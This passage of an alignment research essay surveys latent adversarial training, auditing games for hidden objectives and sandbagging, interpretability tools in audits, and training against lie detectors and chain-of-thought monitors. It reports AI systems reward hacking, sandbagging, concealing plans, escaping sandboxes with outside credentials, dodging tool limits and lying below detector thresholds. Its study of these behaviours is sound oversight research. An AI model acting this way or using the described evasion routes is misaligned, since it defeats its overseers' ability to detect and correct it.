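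*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed by finding attacks on a smaller copy of the model. The copy keeps the neurons that score highest on a measure of importance, so the method makes limited use of information about the model's internals. Some current work still uses fairly small models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (September 2026) applies latent training to three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

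### How close is this to the 2019 proposal?

Hubinger's proposal and these experiments all train a model against failures that an adversary finds, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Hubinger's 2019 proposal | Redwood's classifier | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary produces | A description of a situation | A complete text | A limited change to activations |
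| Who or what finds it | Amp(M) | People, later with a tool | Usually a gradient-based search |
| How training identifies bad behaviour | Amp(M) inspects the model and judges it | People label the text | A formula compares the output with example answers |
| Whether the penalty includes the chance of meeting the situation | Yes | No | No |
| Whether anyone must understand the internals | Yes | No | No |

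The changed activations take the place of a pseudo-input, but they may not correspond to any situation the model could encounter because, as Casper and colleagues note, real inputs can't generally produce every possible internal state. They limited each changed activation to the range they had seen in the current batch of examples, but values that are each within range may still be impossible in combination.

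In the RSA example, raising the right activation simulates an input that contains the factors. But a gradient search does not specifically favor that change, and might instead push the later layers directly towards a harmful answer. Training would then protect the model against an internal state that never occurs and leave the real trigger intact. The backdoor results suggest that the method can still help with real triggers, but researchers could check this only because they knew what the triggers were.

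The limit ε also can't substitute for a deployment probability. A small change to the activations may be impossible in practice, while a request in another language could change them a great deal and still be common. In Hubinger's version, the overseer could give an impossible situation almost no weight. It couldn't easily do that with a perturbation, because it would see only a long list of numbers and not the situation they represent. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that a single perturbation that causes failures on many inputs might be easier to interpret.

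Amplified oversight could add two things to latent training that the 2024 experiments did not include. First, Amp(M) could provide the desired and undesired examples when people might not know which answer to reward, as with a contract thousands of pages long. Second, an overseer could inspect a successful attack and try to describe the situation it represents.

The latent training experiments support one premise of relaxed adversarial training: an adversary can help remove a failure without producing the input that triggers it. But they don't test whether Amp(M) can estimate a model's chance of behaving unacceptably, whether training can lower that estimate without fooling the overseer, or whether a capable model can be readable enough to pass the overseer's check. Hubinger considered this last condition the core problem, and latent training avoids it by not requiring anyone to read the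 model.

Planted backdoors also don't show how the method would work against a model that became deceptive on its own. Jermyn expected latent training to fail once deception was well established, because the model might disguise the relevant computation. Sheshadri and colleagues removed existing backdoors, but their models had no plan to protect the backdoors.

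## Do overseers judge better when they can see inside the model?

Researchers use auditing games to test whether overseers judge a model better when they can examine its internals. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first team knows the flaw, researchers can compare the results of white-box auditors, who can examine the model's internals, with those of black-box auditors, who can only give it inputs and read its outputs. Olah's team played a game based on the same principle with an image classifier. An audit before release resembles a single round of intermittent oversight.

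White-box access can help only if the model's internals contain information that its behaviour doesn't reveal, and the overseer can find that information and draw the right conclusion from it. So far, the evidence that such information exists is stronger than the evidence that an AI-assisted overseer can use it.

### Human auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later set of auditing experiments.

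Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, black-box access was not enough to identify these models. A model that hides an ability can give the same wrong answers as a model that lacks it, so an auditor may be unable to tell them apart from their answers alone. This shows a limit of behavioural evidence, but it doesn't show that an auditor who looked inside the model would succeed.

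Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because auditors differ in skill and can't play again once they know the answer. Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed.

### Agents as auditors

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced human investigators with AI agents, which can repeat the same investigation many times without remembering the answer. The investigator agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, which it then tested and confirmed.

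The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, working on the same model that Marks and colleagues had given to human teams. It tended to stick to its early ideas. The success rate rose to 42% when Bricken and colleagues ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings. Combining them was difficult because most of the agents had not found the objective.

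Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to winning this game. This is direct evidence that an AI overseer can use a model's internals. But the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models. The agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't, so the tools that helped them most may not be the most helpful to people.

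An agent in the same project holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review. Testing for a known problem is evidently much easier than discovering one. Another agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

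### Looking inside or asking better questions

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattering every user, leaning towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and expressing scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. Some models only learned to imitate answers with the confession removed. For others, training also penalized the original confessions, which made these models more secretive. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models.

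The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It produced 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) while investigating, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The agent had several white-box tools for examining the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that are easier to name. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations in plain language. The logit lens estimates what the model would output if its computation ended at an earlier layer. Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction, such as towards honesty, and the agent compares the resulting answers with the model's normal ones.

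The most effective tools needed no access to activations. A second model wrote many varied prompts for the model being tested, and the agent read the results. The agent succeeded 58.0% of the time when the prompts had the tested model continue raw text outside any conversation, 53.2% when that model wrote the user's next message instead of its own, and 51.6% when it was given the opening words of its answer.

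The average effect of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| What the model learned the behaviour from | How it learned not to confess | Agent's success with white-box tools, compared with conversation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations | Imitation only | About 34% either way |
| Documents | Confessions also penalized | 3.5 points lower |
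| Conversations | Confessions also penalized | 3.8 points lower |

White-box tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit. On the more secretive models, the agent did worse with these tools than without them. This is discouraging for an overseer of a deceptive model, but black-box tools also stopped helping on the hardest models. When a model had learned its behaviour from conversations and had been penalized in training for confessing, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

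Some gains were much larger than the averages. By conversation alone, the agent found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight. The tool showed features related to regulation and to criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools, so better questions could reveal as much here as access to the model's internals. None of the white-box tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When that model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version of the model.

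### From evidence to the right conclusion

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, the researchers had trained a model to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked for that kind of cheating.

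The agent could also waste black-box evidence in the same way. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but it interpreted the enthusiasm as sycophancy and gave the wrong answer.

Tools could also mislead the agent. When researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often produced false reports of their own misalignment, which the agent then investigated. It succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 35.5% using conversation alone. Raw output from the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle was so long and noisy that the researchers had to filter it in several stages before the agent could use it.

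Part of the gap may come from the agent, since a stronger one might ask better follow-up questions. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how they package a tool will matter less as agents improve. But the same problem appears in Christiano's plagiarism example, where access to the activations wasn't enough.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a newer method that tries to solve this by training Claude to explain its own activations in English. The method checks each explanation by converting the text back into activations and comparing them with the originals. An explanation that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction worse.

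*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents using these autoencoders outperformed baseline agents on an automated auditing benchmark and could succeed without the target model's training data. This is better evidence than the AuditBench averages that an AI overseer can use a model's internals. An explanation that reconstructs the activations well can still contain false sentences, so an overseer needs other ways to check it.

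*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an independent commentary on the method, describes one check on explanations of a model's activations. Researchers told Claude in its instructions that even numbers earn a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward, but the explanation of its activations did mention it. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations at a single token. Claude switched to an odd number, which showed that the explanation had described something that affected the answer.

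### Internals in developers' own audits

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's 2026 cards report on interpretability work as well as behavioural tests. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before making it available in agentic tools inside the company. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of part of that model's card, reports that when the model did something forbidden, its internal activity often showed signs of rule-breaking and concealment, even when its written reasoning did not.

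In one case that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its activations showed that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. Only the cheating was visible in its behaviour. An overseer that judges acceptability needs to know about the hidden thought as well to tell deliberate concealment from an honest mistake. Anthropic reported a similar finding in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and interpretability indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

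A model's internals can also indicate whether it believes it is being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the natural language method found signs of this belief on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and on under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Claude rarely mentioned the suspicion. Without evidence from the internals, an overseer might assume that good behaviour on such a test shows how the model behaves in ordinary use.

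In tests of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, and deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in earlier models. This could mean that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. But steering a model's internal representations can also produce behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show, as with the false confessions in AuditBench, so the increase doesn't measure how deceptive the model would be in real use.

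Alignment assessments still rely heavily on behavioural tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated behavioural audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far.

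Claude Mythos 5.2, released that November, shows why good scores may not be enough. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Most tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, but it suspected that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, and also uses interpretability, monitoring during training, transcript reviews and external testing.

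These assessments are part of Anthropic's case that its models are safe to use. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its alignment assessment makes severe, widespread and undetected misalignment unlikely, but lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, Anthropic accepted when it released Mythos 5.2 that the model's greater capabilities weakened this claim, but thought its other arguments were sufficient. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low.

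### Auditors from the same family

Anthropic's auditors include Claude models, so its audits face a version of the problem that Hubinger saw in building Amp(M) from M. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. It also argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognizes tests. The critique argues that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

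Anthropic has tested its models for one simple form of bias, which is rating a transcript better when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, from the same third-party summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, but the difference for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Haiku 4.5 was also the auditor in AuditBench, though its targets there were Llama models. The test can't rule out blind spots that an auditor shares with its target, because these could affect its ratings no matter who it is told wrote the transcript.

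A human auditor working with an AI agent has done well on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release auditing methods on five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and two were benign. The auditor and the agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the benign models. But with only three saboteurs, a method with about a 37% chance of catching each one would still catch all three in one test out of twenty. The test also provides little evidence about saboteurs that try to look safe, and those are the ones for which an overseer would most want to see inside the model.

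### Can interpretability find deception?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and learn what dangerous knowledge a model has. Otherwise, they can discover a jailbreak only by trying it.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubted that current research would produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or anything else. Interpretability tools make mistakes, and researchers often have no independent record of a model's thoughts to check them against. It is also hard to prove that a model isn't deceptive, because researchers who find no deception may have looked in the wrong place. Nanda thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could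 get around black-box methods too. He recommends a portfolio of imperfect methods that includes interpretability.

Nanda went further in an interview that year with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, probably dead. But Nanda also called himself "a big convert to probes" because these simple tools work, and he did not want people to conclude that the field should shrink.

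In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explained that his team would stop trying to fully reverse-engineer models and instead work on problems where researchers can measure success on current models. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

Some of the replies to his May post were more pessimistic about interpretability than he was. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version doubted that a developer could convince other people that a model was deceptive with evidence that didn't come from its behaviour. The commenter also thought it wasn't obvious that interpretability would help anyone safely use a model they knew was scheming, and so considered it a worse target for research. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter agreed that a model could learn to defeat current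 methods by hiding its intentions, but thought interpretability might still be useful for checking whether a model's written reasoning matches its actual reasoning.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier critique, argues that anything researchers want to do with interpretability is probably better done without it, especially for deceptive alignment. The AuditBench averages are consistent with this, since the best tools there were black-box. The findings about hidden test awareness are harder to reconcile with it, because the model's statements gave little sign of what its activations showed.

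Nanda's argument is a bigger problem for relaxed adversarial training than for ordinary audits. An audit is useful if it sometimes catches a dangerous model, but Hubinger's overseer must also be able to approve a safe one. If interpretability can expose some deception but can't give much assurance that none remains, the overseer could reject some bad models but would have little basis for approving good ones.

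### Planted and natural flaws

Researchers plant flaws in models so that they know the right answer when they score an audit. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant flaws changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A problem that emerged gradually over all of training might be spread much more widely. This would particularly affect white-box tools, so even their modest gains in AuditBench may overstate how much they help with flaws that weren't planted.

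The games also simplify the auditor's job. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses at it. In a real audit, there may be nothing to find, and someone would have to investigate each wrong guess. Treutlein and colleagues' test addresses this problem by including two benign models, but two are too few to show how often an auditor would flag a safe model.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also reports failures that nobody planted. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. The cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. In most of them, Claude was getting past an obstacle,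 which is quite unlike a secret loyalty or a hidden wish to flatter. An auditor's success at finding a secret preference may therefore be weak evidence that the auditor would anticipate these actions.

White-box tools have helped with at least one naturally occurring fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and natural language explanations of its activations helped Anthropic find the training data responsible. The fault was already visible in the model's answers, so the tools only helped explain it. Developers could then correct the specific data without using the activation readings as a training signal.

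## What happens when a model is trained on what inspection finds?

When an overseer finds signs of deception inside a model, developers can discard the model or look for the cause in its training data. Relaxed adversarial training instead turns the finding into a penalty, which training then reduces. The penalty may fall because the model has stopped deceiving, or because the overseer can no longer detect the deception. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, so they also disagree about whether to train on inspection findings.

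### Preventing deception or hiding it

Hubinger hoped that a penalty applied throughout training would steer a model away from deception before it learned to hide anything. But any parameter change that lowers the overseer's estimate of deception also lowers the penalty. Suppose a contract-writing model plans to plant a harmful clause, and a probe detects the plan. Training might remove the plan, or it might leave the plan in place and change the activations that the probe reads. Both changes would lower the penalty equally. Hubinger called this overfitting to the oversight signal, and it can happen without any intent on the model's part.

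In 2018, Christiano worried about repeatedly training a model on what inspection finds. Suppose a model could fail in 100 ways and the overseer could understand 95 of them. Training could remove all 95, and the overseer would then find nothing wrong with a model that still had five ways to fail. Christiano would have trained on the findings only if he had a great deal of faith in the tools. If developers doubted the tools and found one potential catastrophe with them, he thought they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

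A commenter on Hubinger's 2019 post similarly objected that if training includes a test of acceptability, the model learns to appear acceptable. If it isn't actually acceptable, its bad behaviour is now harder to detect, and the developers have in effect trained it to be deceptively aligned.

Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the test has to work only until a model becomes deceptive, because it is meant to prevent that. Until then, the developers face ordinary overfitting rather than a model trying to trick them. He thought the overfitting was solvable and hoped that checking for myopia would make it easier.

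This makes deception much easier to catch if skilled deceivers develop only from clumsy ones that the test can detect. But a model might deceive very rarely and, when it does, form habits that later lead to harmful actions. An overseer that inspected the model while it followed such a habit would find no deceptive reasoning to penalize.

Overfitting is also harder to detect here than in ordinary machine learning, where developers test a model on examples they kept out of training. Held-out examples don't help if the overseer misjudges those too. Developers need either the right answers or a different test that training hasn't affected. In experiments, researchers can supply the right answers themselves.

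### A lie detector for the people who rate answers

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests whether training a model with a lie detector makes it honest or teaches it to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave, of the research organization FAR.AI, built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each has background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer says no and mentions how much usage has grown.

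The experiment simulates two kinds of rater. Expensive raters recognize and reject lies, while cheap raters prefer a lie to the truth unless warned. Cundy and Gleave used expensive ratings of 5% of the examples to train a probe on the model's activations. Cheap raters handled the rest, but an expensive rater reviewed any answer the probe flagged as a lie.

In the simulation, an undetected lie is worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. The chance that a rater prefers an undetected lie to the truth is then

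e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73

Raters usually reject a detected lie. A model can therefore still earn the most by lying, as long as the probe misses the lie.

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B on these ratings in two ways. The first trained the model directly on the fixed pairs of answers. The second used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several answers of its own to each question and a reward model trained on the ratings scored them. The table shows how often three of the resulting models lied on the same 100 questions.

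| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during rating | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, the share of deceptive answers jumped to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. With fixed pairs, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave think the difference comes from exploration. A model that tries several answers to a question learns which lies earn a high score, but a model trained on one fixed pair per question has much less chance to learn this.

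A third factor was a penalty, common in reinforcement learning, for moving too far from the starting model. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a very weak penalty, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies.

The 68% and 91% figures come from the same detector at different thresholds. At the first threshold, it wrongly flags one truthful answer in 1,000, and at the second, one in 100. For a million truthful answers, that means 1,000 or 10,000 unnecessary reviews. Developers who want to save money on raters therefore have a reason to choose the first threshold, even though it makes a deceptive model more likely.

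The evasion was also incomplete. The model that lied in 93% of its answers kept nearly all of those lies below the detector's threshold, but many still scored much higher than truthful answers. A lower threshold would have exposed many of them, but it would also have flagged more truthful answers.

The effect on stronger models is hard to predict. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all of which had already received some training in honesty. Detectors become more accurate in larger models, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. With the same detector, a more accurate reward model generally led to more lying. Developers of reasoning models have also been weakening the penalty that helped keep the model honest.

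The detector in this experiment only warned the raters and never scored the model directly, but the warnings were enough to teach the model to evade it. This is a problem for approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling, in which a person with AI help rates the model's work. If that person consults a probe before rating the work, the developers are training on the probe, even if they haven't added it to the reward.

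### Internal features as rewards

Training on a probe can also produce the intended behaviour. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make with apparent confidence. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check claims made by Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model. They then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

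When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it in a separate exchange. Other probes estimated whether a withdrawal or correction had resolved the error. Gemma's reward was this estimate multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance.

The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original Gemma, but only 10 percentage points came from Gemma itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into an answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer. The last 13 came from the errors the corrections fixed. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections did about as well as the trained one without them, which hallucinated 31% less than the original. Training on the probes alone therefore achieved much less than the 58% reduction.

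Gemma does not seem to have evaded the probes. Gemini checked Gemma's claims using web searches, not the probes, and found fewer false ones. Gemma also made about as many checkable claims as before, an average of 63.4 per answer compared with 63.6, so it hadn't just become vague. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed, though its score on one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2. But Prasad and colleagues used the same Gemini procedure to train the probes and evaluate the result. They checked many verdicts by hand, but they could still have missed a mistake that Gemini made in both steps.

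Prasad and colleagues had expected that a model might learn to evade the probes, so during training they ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processed text written by the model being trained, and the probes were applied to the copy's activations. Training could change the text but not how the copy represented it. Afterwards, the reward probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations, though the researchers caution that more training might change this.

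The frozen copy makes the probes harder to corrupt but provides less information. Its activations show how the original model represents a text, not what the new model computed while writing it. If a model that drafts contracts learned during training to plant harmful clauses that look harmless, a probe on the copy might detect nothing wrong. In this respect, the probe is much like an ordinary reward model, which also uses a network's activations to score a text.

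Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations. Relaxed adversarial training requires penalizing a model for what its own computation contains as training changes the model, so neither experiment tests that requirement.

The two experiments may have ended differently because they rewarded different things. Training tends to reinforce whatever most easily improves the score. Cundy and Gleave's raters preferred undetected lies, so the model could earn the most reward by evading the detector. Gemma had no comparable reward for false claims, and its activations already contained information about which claims were doubtful. A probe is more likely to survive training when the rest of the reward doesn't favour the behaviour the probe is meant to prevent. Developers who train a model on human approval can't count on this, because people may approve of a convincing lie.

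They do have a financial reason to try. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the judge for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, whereas the probes cost about $3,800.

### Chain of thought as an intermediate case

Developers can also train on a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it generates before it answers. An overseer can read this text without transparency tools, and training can shape it like any other output. But it is also part of how the model reaches its answer, because the reasoning generated so far is input to what the model generates next.

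The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, explains that monitoring a model's chain of thought is useful because standard models can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. The written reasoning often, but not always, matches the internal computation. Monitoring is therefore most effective against harms that require complex reasoning. A model that can do something harmful without much thought may leave no written sign of it.

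In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when a monitor detected plans for reward hacking in its chain of thought. According to Cundy and Gleave, the model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, though it could still contain bad behaviour. The OpenAI researchers proposed training only against monitors that have access to the model's outputs but not its reasoning.

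*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model's reasoning may become misleading even when developers penalize only its output. Suppose a model drafting a contract writes in its reasoning that nobody will read page 3,000, then puts a harmful clause there. If developers penalize only the clause, the model may learn a general habit of producing text that looks safe, and apply it to its reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking contract more likely, so training reinforces both. The researchers propose a way to reduce each effect.

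Training on outputs changes a model's internal computation even when nobody rewards or penalizes the activations. A transparency tool such as a probe could therefore stop working even if developers have never used it in training.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that current models have trouble controlling their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide it deliberately. This is reassuring, but training can alter the reasoning without any deliberate effort by the model, so the limitation doesn't make it safe to penalize what a monitor finds there.

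### What developers do now

OpenAI has a policy of not grading chains of thought directly during reinforcement learning, but has not always managed to follow it. An automated search found that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models and two smaller ones. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the models' reasoning harder to monitor, but could not rule out effects that are difficult to measure.

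Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how grading a model's chain of thought could make a misaligned goal harder to detect. The accidental grading affected 1.5% of training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal in one in a thousand of those, or about 15 in every million episodes overall, and received a lower reward each time, it could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Its score on a general test of monitorability wouldn't change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

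Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding the earlier one.

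OpenAI now publishes monitorability results in its system cards and has added them to older cards. It has also released datasets and code so that other developers can run many of the same tests. This helps outsiders notice a general decline in monitorability, but it may not help them notice a rare omission like the one Redwood describes.

Developers can also monitor training without rewarding the model for what the monitor finds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger safeguards at every stage of training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, these include chain-of-thought monitors and classifiers that read activations. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they stop the process that caused it.

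An alarm puts much less pressure on the model than a penalty does, because people make only a few decisions in response to an alarm, while training adjusts every parameter to avoid a penalty. Some pressure remains, though, because engineers who keep changing the training until the alarms stop may end up with a model that misbehaves without triggering them.

Researchers disagree about how soon the largest developers might train on activations. In an online discussion, one argued that these developers would be reluctant to add anything to a training process so complicated and expensive without a large benefit. Another thought the engineering would take a few days at most.

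### Can some tools be kept in reserve?

A held-out tool is one that developers keep out of training so they can test the trained model with it. Suppose 1,000 training runs with different methods produce 200 trustworthy models and 800 untrustworthy ones, and that 95% of the trustworthy models and 5% of the untrustworthy ones pass the test. If developers discard every model that fails, 190 trustworthy and 40 untrustworthy models remain, so about 83% of the remaining models are trustworthy.

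Now suppose that they train each model until it passes. If an untrustworthy model needs only a small change to pass, all 800 may pass without becoming trustworthy. Every model would then pass, but only 20% would be trustworthy, so the same test would no longer provide any information.

Holding a test back works only if training produces good models often enough. If just 10 of the 1,000 models were trustworthy, and the test passed 80% of those and 40% of the rest, only about 2% of the models that passed would be trustworthy. The methods might also fail for a shared reason, so trying another wouldn't help. And each discarded model could have been very expensive to train.

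*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect signs of good behaviour. The post accepts that this partly selects for hidden misbehaviour, but argues that it can also produce the behaviour developers want. All training uses imperfect measures, including ordinary human ratings, so a ban on training on model internals needs evidence that they are especially fragile. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues for using some measures in training and reserving others, because the reserved measures determine how well developers can measure alignment afterwards.

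*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* gives the human brain as an example of such training. People feel good when they believe that a friend they can't see is happy, so the brain's reward seems to respond to an internal belief. But the post agrees with critics that the straightforward version of this training is a bad idea for language models.

Critics give a practical reason for not training on a model's internals in particular. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and if that becomes unreliable, they can examine the activations. If they train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, they have no deeper record to check, and may be unable to tell whether they fixed the problem or only lost the ability to detect it.

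The opposing argument is that a model's internals offer many kinds of evidence. Training against one probe might leave others accurate, or researchers might be able to fit a new probe afterwards. Repeatedly fitting new probes during training could be riskier than using a frozen one, because it might push the model towards representations that no simple probe can read. These are guesses that experiments could test.

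In proposals that combine amplified oversight with transparency tools, reserving tools for testing also deprives the overseer of evidence. If developers reserve every tool, the overseer is in the same position as the one in Christiano's plagiarism example, who rates a copied essay without evidence that the model copied it. Developers could give the overseer some tools and reserve others, but this helps only if the reserved tools remain reliable after the model is trained against the others.

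A commenter on the debate about proxies suggested an experiment in which researchers would take several methods for detecting planted behaviours, train a model against one of them, and measure how much the behaviour decreases. They would then check whether the other methods had become worse at detecting the misbehaviour that remained.

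## Were oversight and interpretability ever separate in the field's lists of proposals?

Lists of alignment proposals usually put oversight and interpretability under separate headings, and developers who argue over whether to train on inspection findings also treat them as two things they can combine or keep apart. The two might have different purposes, with amplified oversight judging a model's outputs and interpretability checking its aims. They might use different methods, since oversight can work from outputs alone and interpretability needs the model's internals. Or the separation might only be organisational, with different teams, funding and headings for work that belongs together.

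Oversight and interpretability use different methods, but their purposes overlap much more. An overseer may need to look at a model's internals to judge whether an essay is plagiarised, and an overseer checking a model's aims may need help from AI. The lists discussed here mostly separate the two in their headings and connect them in the text. They differ on whether an overseer has to see inside the model or only does better if it can.

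### Counting the 2020 proposals

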